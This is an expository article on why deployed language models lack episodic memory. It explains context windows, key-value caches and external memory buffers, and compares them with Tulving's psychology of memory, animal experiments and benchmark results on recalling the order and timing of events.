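# Episodic Memory and External Memory Buffers in Deployed Language Models

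## What a deployed language model keeps after it answers

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which short piece of text should come next. A company trains the model on a very large body of text, then deploys it so that people and other programs can send it requests. Only training changes the model, so the numbers that make it up are the same on Thursday as they were on Monday, and they retain nothing from Monday's conversation.

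Someone who solves a problem at work on Monday will usually remember on Thursday that it happened, roughly when, and how it turned out. Psychologists call this episodic memory: lasting memory of particular events together with their time, place and circumstances. A deployed language model has no episodic memory of its own, so developers save text outside the model, in a store called an external memory buffer, and later put selected parts back into the model's input.

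### How an answer comes about

A language model processes text as tokens, chunks that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Software splits the incoming text into tokens and turns each into numbers. The model then does arithmetic on those numbers using its weights, which are themselves numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. The weights determine how the model turns input into output. Running a trained model this way, without changing its weights, is called inference.

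Each pass through the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer or when it reaches a length limit. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes language models as engines that take in a token sequence, output a distribution over the next token, and sample from it.

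With θ for the weights and y for the answer, the whole procedure fits on one line:

y ~ f_θ(context)

The tilde means "drawn from". The context is everything in the input, and f_θ(context) is a probability distribution over possible answers, with one factor for each token:

P(y | context) = p_θ(y₁ | context) × p_θ(y₂ | context, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | context, y₁, y₂) × …

The answer is drawn at random, so the same question asked twice can get two different replies, and the difference is not evidence that the model remembers the first time. Apart from chance, only θ and the context appear on the right-hand side, so anything else that influences an answer must be in one of them.

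The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one request. OpenAI counts the input, the output and any intermediate reasoning towards this limit. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, gives a window of one million tokens for the newer models and 200,000 for the others. The page compares the window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. If the input alone is too long, the service rejects the request.

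### The key-value cache

While a model writes, the software running it builds up a temporary store called the key-value cache. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then uses their values. A token's keys and values stay the same once the model has computed them, so the software keeps them instead of recomputing them at every step.

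The cache is a by-product of computation, not a memory of the conversation. Any copy of the model with the same weights can recompute it from the same tokens, so no information is lost if the cache is deleted, though recomputing it takes time and money.

Providers keep the cache for a while after an answer, in case another request opens with the same text. At the rates OpenAI charges for most of its newer models, processing a long opening shared by ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without the cache. OpenAI keeps the cache for at least 30 minutes by default, and customers can pay for at least 12 hours. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists lifetimes of five minutes or one hour, after which Anthropic promptly deletes the cache. With either provider, a later request can use the cache only if it begins with exactly the same text, so somebody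 has to supply that text again.

### The weights before and after

No step in the loop above changes the model's weights, θ. A session is one continuous conversation or task run. If θ₀ denotes the weights at the start of a session and θ₁ the weights at the end, then θ₁ = θ₀, regardless of the session's length or content. A model whose weights stay fixed in this way is called a frozen model.

Developers also keep deployed models fixed as a matter of policy. Anthropic, for example, does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and releases a changed version under a new name. In 2024, when users suspected that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same file, which never changes. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the reply on his weblog. This is a company's statement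 about its own system, but it fits how such services have to work. If a server retained a trace of one customer's conversation, the trace would be of little use to that customer if the next message went to another server.

Companies train new models, and some of the training text may come from conversations, though OpenAI excludes data sent through its programming interface unless the customer explicitly consents. This training produces another model with different weights months later, too late to help a session that starts within days. Developers keep a deployed model's weights fixed for three reasons. Continual retraining is expensive and complicated, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes. Customers can test and rely on Anthropic's dated versions only if those versions don't change. Finally, a model can reproduce private text stored in its weights word for word. *Memory in Large Language Models*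 (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews this risk.

### Why a chat seems to continue

A chatbot still takes account of what the user wrote ten minutes ago because the software sends the earlier turns to the model again with each new message.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, gives an example with two requests. The first contains only the greeting "Hello, Claude" (12 input tokens), and the model replies "Hello!". The user then asks for a description of language models, and the developer's program sends the greeting, the reply and the new question together (30 input tokens). The model processes this second request from scratch, and the only link to the first is that its text is included. Engineers call such a service stateless, meaning that each request must include everything the answer depends on.

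Anthropic lets developers write earlier replies in the model's name that the model never produced. The model has no record of its own to check them against, so the transcript is f_θ's only source for what was said before.

Because each request resends the whole conversation, total processing grows roughly with the square of the number of exchanges. If each exchange adds k tokens, the request for the nth exchange carries about nk tokens, and the model has processed about kn(n+1)/2 tokens by then. After twenty exchanges of 500 tokens, the transcript is 10,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 105,000. This repeated processing is a large part of why providers use the cache.

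Some services store the conversation so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, and OpenAI calls its newer interface stateful for this reason. A program can refer to a stored conversation by its identifier and send only the new message. OpenAI's servers keep the transcript in a database outside the model and put it back into the input with each request, so the model itself does not remember the conversation. The company still bills every earlier token in the chain as input each time.

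Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not be available to them later in the same conversation. On older Claude models, Anthropic removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so in the third turn the model's input includes its previous answers but not the reasoning that led to them.

### Learning within the context

A frozen model can still learn a task during a session. If a user pastes in five customer complaints labeled by the company's staff, then a sixth without a label, a good model will label the sixth the way the staff would, even though their labeling scheme did not appear in its training. This ability to learn a task from examples or instructions in the context, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Once the five examples are removed from the context, the model can no longer apply the company's scheme.

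Zhang and colleagues collect several partial explanations of how in-context learning works. One involves small circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. In other theories, the model's computation amounts to Bayesian updating, or to something like a round of training with the weights fixed. In all of these accounts, the weights θ don't change. The output changes because f_θ receives a different context, and *Memento-Skills* concludes that with θ fixed, all adaptation must come from the input.

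That leaves three places where information can be kept: the weights, the context, and an external store, meaning any file or database outside the model. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, divides the memory of language models the same way and counts the key-value cache as part of the context. Information in the external store can affect an answer only after a program copies it into the context. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code copies in notes from earlier sessions at the start of a new one.

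Zhang and colleagues add a fourth kind of memory, for records of events and procedures. They also object that researchers disagree about whether a document fetched from a database is external memory or contextual memory. Classifying memory by where it is stored settles most of this. The document in the database is in external memory, while the copy in the input is in contextual memory and lasts as long as the context does. Records of events are a kind of content, and they also have to be stored somewhere.

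### An agent on Monday and on Thursday

The gap matters most for agents. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a file. The surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Within a session, the agent's history is a growing list of observations, reasoning steps and actions, all held in the context. Cao and colleagues point out that this experience is lost when the session ends or the window is full. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

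Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its data pipeline, the set of programs that moves each day's orders into the tables behind the sales reports. The main job starts at 01:30 every night. On Monday morning an engineer asks the agent why the night's run failed. The agent opens the log, finds that the job could not write to the database, checks what else was running at the time, and discovers that the nightly backup keeps the tables locked until 02:00. It reruns the job successfully, moves the regular start to 02:15, and reports that the nightly job must not start before the backup ends at 02:00. The engineer then closes the session, and nobody writes the rule down.

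On Thursday a colleague opens a new session. The sales team would like its figures an hour earlier; can the agent arrange that?

The weights are the same as before Monday. They may well encode the fact that backups can lock a database, which many manuals mention, but they do not encode the time at which this company's backup ends. That time was in Monday's context, along with the log and the whole investigation, but the software cleared the context when the session closed. The key-value cache expired within hours at most, and even if it had lasted until Thursday, it would have matched only a request that began with Monday's text. The external store is empty because nobody saved anything to it.

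In the notation from above, Thursday's answer is y ~ f_θ(c), where c holds the agent's standing instructions, its list of tools and the colleague's request. Neither θ nor c depends on Monday's conversation, so when the session opens, the distribution over what the agent will do is the same as if that conversation had never happened. This is a stronger claim than saying the agent has a poor memory. A person who has forgotten the details may still feel uneasy about early start times, but nothing in θ or c could carry such a feeling over from Monday.

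The company's systems still hold traces of Monday's work. The schedule now reads 02:15, and the log of the failed run is probably still on a disk. When the agent opens the schedule, it sees the new start time but not the reason for it, so 02:15 looks arbitrary. The log would help, but nothing in the request suggests reading it. A careful model might check for conflicts before moving any night-time job, find the backup, and repeat Monday's investigation to work out the rule. If it does not check, it will move the job an hour earlier, to 01:15, and the job will fail for the reason the agent found on Monday.

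## What episodic memory is

On Thursday the agent still has its general knowledge of backups and databases, but it lacks Monday's discovery about one company's backup. In 1972, the experimental psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished these two kinds of memory as semantic memory, for general knowledge, and episodic memory, for particular events. Psychologists still disagree about what episodic memory requires. Under some definitions a machine could have it fairly easily, while under others nobody could ever tell whether a machine had it.

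### Tulving's distinction

The idea of episodic memory came out of a conference in Pittsburgh in 1971. Several speakers presented models of semantic memory, then a new term for the knowledge of meanings that lets people use language. As Renoult and Rugg recount in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, the talks puzzled Endel Tulving because they seemed to have little to do with remembering events. In a 1972 chapter, he defined episodic memory as a system that stores information about "temporally dated episodes or events, and temporal-spatial relations among these events". He described semantic memory as a "mental thesaurus" of words, concepts and the rules for using them. He later widened that definition to cover knowledge of the world in general, since people know many things they can't readily put into words.

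An episodic memory refers to its owner's past. Semantic memory keeps no record of how its contents were learned, which is why most people know that Paris is the capital of France but not when they learned it. But semantic memory supports inference and generalization, so someone who knows that backups lock databases can apply that fact to a database she has never seen.

Tulving first offered the distinction between episodic and semantic memory as a convenience. In a 1983 book he made the stronger claim that they are two systems and that one can work without the other. The most striking evidence came from a patient known as K.C., whose case Tulving describes in *Episodic Memory* (2002). K.C. was 30 when a motorcycle accident damaged his brain. His intelligence and language remained normal, he could play chess, and he knew the address of his childhood home and the make and color of a car he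 had once owned. But he could not recall any event from his life except those of the last minute or two.

K.C. still knew how stalactites differ from stalagmites, but he could not remember having to leave his home for days, along with tens of thousands of others, after a train carrying deadly chemicals derailed nearby. Few people rehearse the difference between stalactites and stalagmites, so his case counts against some critics' suspicion that facts survive such injuries only because people rehearse them more often than events.

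The researchers also taught him new material. Over many spaced sessions, he studied 64 three-word sentences such as "student withdrew innuendo", and then had to supply a missing word. He learned slowly, retained what he learned for weeks and months, and never remembered visiting the laboratory. The psychologists Squire and Zola suggest that patients like him might instead learn through a remnant of episodic memory too faint to detect easily. Their explanation is hard to rule out, but Tulving's seems simpler, because the remnant would have to be enough for the patient to learn a sentence but leave him no recollection of the lesson.

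### Remembering and knowing

By 1983 Tulving had also decided that his original definition left out something essential, which he named autonoetic consciousness in 1985. This is a person's awareness of having lived through the event. Recalling a fact involves only noetic awareness, the awareness of knowing something. A participant in a memory experiment may correctly recognize a word with or without recalling seeing it on the list, and the experimenter gets the same answer either way. To tell the two apart, Tulving proposed a test in which participants judge whether they remember seeing each item or just know it was on the list.

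Tulving came to treat autonoetic awareness as a requirement for episodic memory. He writes, "No autonoesis, no mental time travel", and considers episodic memory probably unique to humans.

If episodic memory requires conscious recollection, researchers cannot establish whether animals have it. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* calls this requirement an "intractable barrier", since there is no agreed sign of consciousness in a creature that cannot speak. A language model trained on human writing, by contrast, can produce the sentence "I remember Monday clearly" whether or not Monday's transcript is in its context. Because the remember-or-know test relies on verbal reports, no bird would pass it, but almost any chatbot would.

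Even in people, the feeling of remembering does not always match the accuracy of the memory. Renoult and Rugg cite patients with damage to the lateral parietal cortex whose memory judgments stay accurate even though they are less confident in them. This is some reason to study the retrieval of events separately from the experience of remembering them.

### Birds that hide food

In 1998 the psychologists Clayton and Dickinson used the 1972 definition to look for behavior showing that an animal remembers what happened, where and when. They studied California scrub-jays, which hide food and recover it later. The jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but the worms spoil over time.

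*Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, describes the design. The researchers raised the birds by hand to control what each bird knew about worms. One group learned that worms decay, while the other only found fresh ones. Each bird hid worms and peanuts and came back after either 4 or 124 hours. After 4 hours, both groups searched for worms. After 124 hours, the birds that had learned about decay searched for peanuts, while the others still searched for worms. The researchers had emptied the hiding places before the test, so the birds could not find the food by smell.

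The case for episodic memory in an animal depends mostly on whether it remembers when an event happened. Memory for what happened and where is weak evidence on its own because, as *Episodic memory in animals?* points out, a rat can learn by association alone to press the left lever for water and the right one for food.

Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, set out three criteria for episodic-like memory. Content means that the animal remembers what happened, where and when. Structure means that these details form a single memory. Flexibility means that the animal can use the memory in ways that were not fixed when it formed. The jays met the flexibility criterion by combining a memory of hiding food with facts they learned only afterwards. Most studies of other species have tested only content. Researchers call this memory "episodic-like" because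 meeting the criteria doesn't show what the animal experiences.

An animal that expects a test might choose its later action while hiding the food, then carry it out without remembering the event. To prevent this, researchers ask unexpected questions about details the animal had no reason to note, and pigeons, rats, dogs and dolphins have all passed such tests. A bigger problem is that people sometimes fail episodic-like tasks, and a person's performance on one need not match their performance on another. Chimpanzees also failed one, and according to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, they found the rewards by associating them with locations. The tasks may well measure several different abilities that are all called episodic-like memory.

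### What each definition would demand of a machine

A program that keeps dated records of what it did, and of how those events relate in time and place, roughly meets Tulving's 1972 definition of episodic memory, if its own runs count as personal experience. His later definition requires consciousness, so a machine with perfect records could still fail to meet it. Nobody knows how to build consciousness on purpose or detect it from outside.

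The behavioral criterion is relatively easy for a program to meet. *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* presents a simple program with a memory that its other parts can search by what, when and where, and it reproduces the results of experiments on cuttlefish. Clayton and Dickinson needed a behavioral test because nobody can read a jay's memory directly. Anyone can inspect the data a program stores, so passing the test adds little to what that inspection would show.

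The unexpected question is a harder test because a store that holds only what somebody judged worth saving may lack the detail that a later task requires. In Monday's session, the backup's end time was one detail among many, and the engineer had not asked for it.

Writers on AI mostly use the term in the behavioral sense. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, for example, applies "episodic memory" to records of the what, when and where of an agent's interactions. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* accepts that AI systems can hold event-like records but adds that these need not involve autonoetic awareness. Both can be right, but the behavioral sense matters for an agent that has to reschedule a job without breaking it, because the job will fail at 01:15 whether or not the agent experiences remembering Monday.

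### Five properties

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turn the concept into something close to a specification for agents built on language models. They ask for five properties:

- Long-term storage: the memory remains available however much text the agent has processed since.
- Explicit reasoning: the agent can answer direct questions about the memory and reason with it.
- Single-shot learning: one exposure is enough.
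- Instance-specific content: the memory is of this event, with the details that set it apart from similar ones.
- Contextual relations: the memory ties the event to when, where and why it happened.

Their table compares episodic memory with three other kinds found in people and animals. Procedural memory is memory for skills, such as riding a bicycle, and working memory is what a person is holding in mind at the moment.

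| Kind of memory | Long-term storage | Explicit reasoning | Single-shot learning | Instance-specific content | Contextual relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Semantic | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Procedural | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Working | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only episodic memory has all five properties, and none of the existing language model methods that Pink and colleagues examined clearly has them all. Working memory has the other four but doesn't last. Procedural memory lasts, but a cyclist can't consult it to answer a question about balance.

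The semantic row is the weakest. According to several studies that Renoult and Rugg cite, people can learn the meaning of a new word from a single exposure, and by 1983 Tulving held that one learning experience can be enough for a semantic memory. If so, the "no" under single-shot learning describes how people usually acquire general knowledge and doesn't mark a boundary. Retaining a fact after one exposure therefore doesn't show that a machine has episodic memory. The two content columns have to separate episodic from semantic memory, and they do so well. "On Monday the 01:30 job failed because the backup held the tables until 02:00" has both properties, while "Backups can lock databases" has neither.

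The list does not include autonoetic consciousness. In psychology, explicit memories are those a person can consciously bring to mind. Pink and colleagues keep the practical part of that idea, the ability to report a memory and reason with it, which an engineer can test for.

### A fast store and a slow store

Pink and colleagues draw on complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly set out in 1995, to explain how the different kinds of memory work together. In this theory, a fast learning system centered on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores single events after one exposure. A slow system in the cortex changes a little with each experience, and so picks up what many experiences have in common. Consolidation gradually transfers information from the fast system to the slow one.

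A toy calculation shows why one system struggles to do both jobs. Suppose a memory consists of one number, m, an estimate of how many minutes the nightly job takes. After a night on which the job took x minutes, the memory updates itself:

m ← m + α(x − m)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. If the estimate m is 40 minutes and the job gets stuck behind the backup one night and takes 100, the estimate rises to 40.6 with α = 0.01 and to 70 with α = 0.5. But a larger α also makes the estimate fluctuate more on ordinary nights. If those nights vary independently around a fixed average, the variance of the estimate settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single night, which is a third for α = 0.5 and about half a percent for α = 0.01.

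The fast learner doesn't even keep the event. After ten more nights of 40 minutes, its estimate is back at 40.03, and no one could tell from that number that anything unusual had happened. To keep both the average and the odd night, a system has to store the odd night separately, with its date, and let the slow estimate learn from many such records. A brain is far more complicated than one number, but a similar conflict arises wherever many memories share the same connections.

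Separate records also let a learner go over an event more than once. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire in sequence as the rat moves from place to place, and they fire again when it rests. Davies and Clayton report that researchers think this replay contributes to learning.

Consolidation discards detail. After a dozen clashes between overnight jobs, an engineer may retain only the habit of checking what else runs at the same time. The habit helps with systems she has never seen, but she still needs the record to know that this company's backup ends at 02:00.

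The distinction between fast and slow learning differs slightly from Tulving's distinction between events and facts. Tulving lists the 1995 paper among works that deny or doubt that there are separate memory systems. K.C.'s progress with the 64 sentences fits either account, since a slow system that learned directly from repeated practice would produce the same result.

### A diary, a server log and a jay

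Suppose K.C. had kept a diary. Its entries would last, and each would describe one dated event with whatever circumstances he recorded. The diary alone would lack one of the five properties, because it can't reason about its entries, but K.C. using the diary would have all five, at least for the events he wrote down and could find again.

Even with the diary, K.C. would still fail Tulving's later test. Tulving reports that no amount of detail about a past event made K.C. recollect it or even find it familiar. Reading the diary would give him more knowledge about his life, of the same kind as his knowledge that he had spent a lot of time at his parents' summer cottage. So whether a diary provides episodic memory depends on the definition, and on whether one is judging the book alone or the book together with its reader. The same choice arises for a language model and its external files.

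A server log meets the criteria less well than a diary does. The log of Monday's failed run records the time, the machine and the error, but not the cause. If the backup writes to its own log, the explanation is split between two logs, and the structure criterion, which requires a single memory of the event, isn't met until somebody connects the two entries. The log also records only what the job did, so it omits the agent's investigation, including the discovery that mattered.

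The jay meets all three behavioral criteria without written records. Of the five properties, explicit reasoning is the one in doubt, because a jay can't be questioned in words. The closest available evidence for it is the jay's flexible use of what it remembers. The experiments also leave open whether a jay remembers anything about why an event happened. It recalls what it does remember when it needs food, without anyone having to select the right record and show it to the bird.

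### The comparison with amnesia

Writers often compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories after an injury or illness. *Nested Learning* (2025) makes this comparison because a model has only what fits in its context window and what its weights acquired during training, and it forms no lasting memories after training ends.

The best-known patient is Henry Molaison, called H.M. in the research literature. Surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. *Memory, modelling and Marr* recounts that afterwards he could hold information in mind for a few minutes but could not form long-term memories. At first glance, the agent seems to be in the same situation on Thursday.

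The comparison does not hold for learning through practice. The psychologist Brenda Milner had H.M. trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember the task or find it familiar. He also built up a mental map of his house by walking through it every day, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*. Other amnesic patients can also learn through practice. The review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes nine patients with a different memory disorder who learned to keep a stylus on a moving target, as nine healthy people did.

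A frozen model does not improve in this way. If it is given the same instructions and the same star on three successive days, it will do no better on the third day than on the first, except by chance.

*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes the usual reading of Milner's experiment. H.M. received explicit verbal instructions every time, so his performance drew on facts as well as skill, and his case doesn't support a clean division between the two. This is a fair point about human memory, but it sharpens the contrast with a language model. A model also gets its instructions anew in each session, but H.M. did better than the day before when he heard his again, so something in him must have changed.

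Some patients also keep learning facts. K.C. learned his sentences, and Tulving mentions another patient, R.S., who learned a good deal about people and news events after losing his episodic memory to a brain infection. In complementary learning systems theory, such patients have lost most of their fast store, but their slow store still takes in a little. A frozen model has an enormous slow store that stopped changing when training ended.

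The comparison with anterograde amnesia is also misleading about older memories. The condition itself leaves them intact, and although H.M. lost some of his, he kept others. Training gives a model general knowledge and some memorized text, but no record of the occasions on which it acquired them. In that respect it is closer to K.C., who knew a great deal but could not remember the events in which he learned it.

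In one way, the comparison with amnesia understates what a model can retain. H.M. could retain new information for minutes, whereas a context window of a million tokens holds the text of several long books for the whole session. An agent can also take in a page of notes about Monday almost at once, if somebody supplies them.

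## Why neither the context window nor the weights provides episodic memory

A page of notes about Monday would help the agent on Thursday, and the model's context window and weights can't replace those notes. Both hold a lot of information, but neither works as a record of events, and they fail in nearly opposite ways.

### Rating the window and the weights

While Monday's session is open, its transcript has every property of episodic memory except long-term storage. The agent can answer questions about this particular run after reading the log once, and the surrounding lines show what happened before and after it.

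Unlike the context window, the weights last, and the model can reason with the facts stored in them. But the model usually needs many examples to learn a fact, and the weights don't preserve the occasions on which the model encountered it.

Pink and colleagues, whose position paper proposed the five properties, also rated particular methods. Two of the methods work on the context. Cache compression shrinks the key-value cache so that more text fits, and state-space models replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. Three others change the weights. Efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights on new data, knowledge editing alters the weights behind a single fact, and context distillation trains a model to answer as if a text were in its context when it is not.

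| Method | Long-term storage | Explicit reasoning | Single-shot learning | Instance-specific content | Contextual relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache compression, state-space models | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Efficient fine-tuning | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Knowledge editing | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no |
| Context distillation | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Knowledge editing gets a "no" for single-shot learning in the table, although the paper's text says the same methods can learn from a single instance. The top row is too favorable to state-space models, since a fixed-size summary has to drop detail as the text grows. Even if either rating were changed, no method would have a "yes" in both the first and last columns, so none of them keeps an event for long together with when, where and why it happened.

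### What it costs to keep everything in context

If the window lacks only duration, one remedy is to make it so long that the software never has to clear it. The main physical cost is the key-value cache, whose size is easy to work out:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Within a layer, several attention heads compare tokens in parallel. Groups of heads can share keys and values, so the formula uses only the number of distinct sets, called key-value heads. The head dimension is the length of each key or value list.

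A large model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and use 2 bytes per number. Storing the keys and values for one token then takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens need about 328 GB.

These are the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download, and *KV-LTM* (2026) derives the same 327,680 bytes from its published configuration. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists 163,840 stored numbers per token for the closely related Llama-3.1-70B, which gives the same total at 2 bytes per number. That model's 70.55 billion weights take up about 141 GB at 2 bytes each, so a million-token cache for one conversation would be more than twice the size of the model. The Llama models accept at most 128,000 tokens, where the cache is 41.9 GB according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

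A token of plain English text takes about four bytes to store, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger than the transcript. That is a good reason to keep the transcript rather than the cache if something has to last for months.

Designers have made the cache much smaller. In the older Vicuna-7B, every attention head stores its own keys and values, and *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates that the cache takes 524,288 bytes per token, more than a Llama model ten times the size of Vicuna needs. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores one compressed list per layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts its cache at 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for the largest Llama 3.1 model. In Kimi-Linear-48B, only 7 of 27 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Based on the figure in *KV-LTM*, that cache takes about 8 GB for a million tokens, and the model also keeps a state of fixed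 size.

Caches continued to shrink in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a cache at a million tokens that is about 2% the size of one in a common design with 8 key-value heads. The same ratio would reduce the 328 GB above to 6.6 GB. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) needs about a quarter as much cache as its predecessor, V4-Flash, while running and an eighth as much in persistent storage.

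Processing a long context also costs money. In *Beyond Fact Retrieval*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4o a book of about 100,000 tokens with every question, at about 25 cents per question. At that rate, a million-token history would cost $2.50 per request before any caching discount, and an agent may make a hundred requests in one session.

### Which passage came first?

Even when a model has enough compute to process a long context, it must still be able to use what the context contains. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) tested one part of this ability, memory for order, in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*. They adapted a task that psychologists use with people and animals, in which the participant goes through a sequence, then sees two pieces of it and judges which came first.

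Their dataset has about 36,000 pairs of 20- or 50-word passages from nine books. The books had only recently entered the public domain in the United States, so the models were less likely to have trained on them. As a check, the researchers first asked the questions without supplying the books. Models scored between 49% and 57%. Guessing gives 50%, so common sense about how stories unfold helped little.

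Most models did well with an excerpt of 250 to 2,500 words in the context. Mixtral 8x22B averaged 95%, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B averaged 93%, but Llama 2 7B scored only 56%. Scores fell as the excerpts grew to 10,000 and 20,000 words, even though these still fit in the window. Mixtral 8x22B dropped to 79%, Mistral 7B from 85% to 65%, and Mixtral 8x7B from 89% to 56%, not far above guessing.

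To test the weights, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B further on the books themselves, in chunks of 5,000 words labeled with the title. They mixed in 3,500 unrelated examples so that the models would still follow instructions. Then they asked about order with no text in the context. The results did not differ substantially from those of versions that had not seen the books or had seen only summaries.

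Part of the reason lies in the arithmetic of training. A training step works out a correction to the weights for each example in a batch and applies the average:

θ ← θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here gᵢ is the correction from example i, B is the number of examples in the batch, and η sets the size of the step. Because a sum is the same in any order, if two chunks of a novel are in the same batch, the new weights are identical whichever chunk comes first in the book. The batches in this experiment held 192 examples.

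That can't be the whole explanation, because passages within one 5,000-word chunk did reach the model in order. Next-token prediction only trains the model to continue a text, which it can usually do without being able to report where in the book a passage appeared.

The experiment is evidence that ordinary training on a text doesn't leave a usable record of its order. It covers only two small models and one training recipe, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that weights could store order.

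The 155 human participants had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* an average of 7.5 days earlier and could not look at it again. They got 64% of the pairs of 50-word passages right, and 76% when the passages were more than 25,000 words apart. Many models easily exceeded these scores with a short excerpt in context, but the readers were answering from memory of a whole novel, which neither of the two trained models could do.

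### Dated events in an invented book

Episodic memory keeps other relations besides order. Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025) tested time, place, people and content together in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*. They generated the books used in the tests, so no model could have seen them before.

Each event in the two books combines one of 100 dates, one of 100 places, one of 100 characters and one of 100 kinds of happening. A language model wrote each event up as a chapter, with the date, place and other details in assigned paragraphs. The sampling made some items common and others rare, so one character might appear in a single chapter and another in a dozen. No two chapters share both date and place, or both date and main character, which keeps the timeline consistent. The short book has 20 chapters and about 10,000 tokens, and the long one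 has 200 chapters and about 103,000 tokens.

Because the researchers chose the events, they knew the correct answers in advance. A typical question names a character and asks for all the dates on which that character appeared. Some questions describe events that are not in the book, and the correct answer is that nothing matches.

The score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of the items in an answer that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct items that the answer includes:

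F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These are averages for the long book, on a scale from 0 to 1, grouped by the number of events that match the question. In the first four rows, the model had the whole book in its context.

| Model | 0 events | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
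| o1-mini | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The 0.97 for o1-mini is weak evidence of recall, because a program that always answered "nothing matches" would score 1 in that column and 0 in the others, and o1-mini came fairly close to doing that. With the book in context, GPT-4o was the only model in the table to do well both on questions with no matching events and on questions with one, but its score also fell when a question had two or more answers.

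The last row shows a test of the weights. Huet and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on all the single-event questions with their answers, so its score of 0.83 on those questions is for material it had trained on. The model learned these answers but little about which events had taken place. It invented an answer to every question about an event that never happened, and it did badly when an answer drew on several events, although its training had included the separate facts.

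GPT-4o's errors are mostly omissions. When Rajesh and colleagues repeated the test with the same model and the same long book, its precision on questions with six or more matching events was 0.81 and its recall was 0.23. Most of the events it listed were right, but it left out more than three quarters of those it should have listed. The researchers' F1 for these questions, 0.33, is lower than the 0.53 in the table, probably in part because they also counted questions about the order of events.

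Those questions are the hardest in the benchmark. When Huet and colleagues asked for the most recent date, location or activity of a character who had several, GPT-4o with the book in context was right 36% of the time. When they asked it to list all the events in order, it named the complete set in 10% of cases, and some of those lists were out of order.

This weakness would matter to the agent with the data pipeline. Suppose the backup ends at 02:00 on Monday, on Wednesday someone changes the end time to 02:30, and the transcripts from both days are in Thursday's context. To move the nightly job safely, the agent has to find both times and know which is newer.

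The models made errors even on the short book, so length is not the only problem. The design is also limited because the chapters are independent of each other. Real events have causes, and a reader who knows why the schedule changed may find the change easier to place in time. The book also states every date explicitly, while real logs and messages often use phrases like "yesterday" and "after the outage".

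### Why length hurts, and what has improved

A small calculation suggests why more text makes it harder to use any one part. An attention head scores how well each earlier token matches the current one, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token scores higher by Δ than each of n irrelevant ones. Its share of the attention is

share = 1 / (1 + n × e^(−Δ))

With a gap of Δ = 10, the relevant token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 others, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To keep that share constant, the gap must grow by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in text length. A model trained mainly on short texts may not have learned gaps that large.

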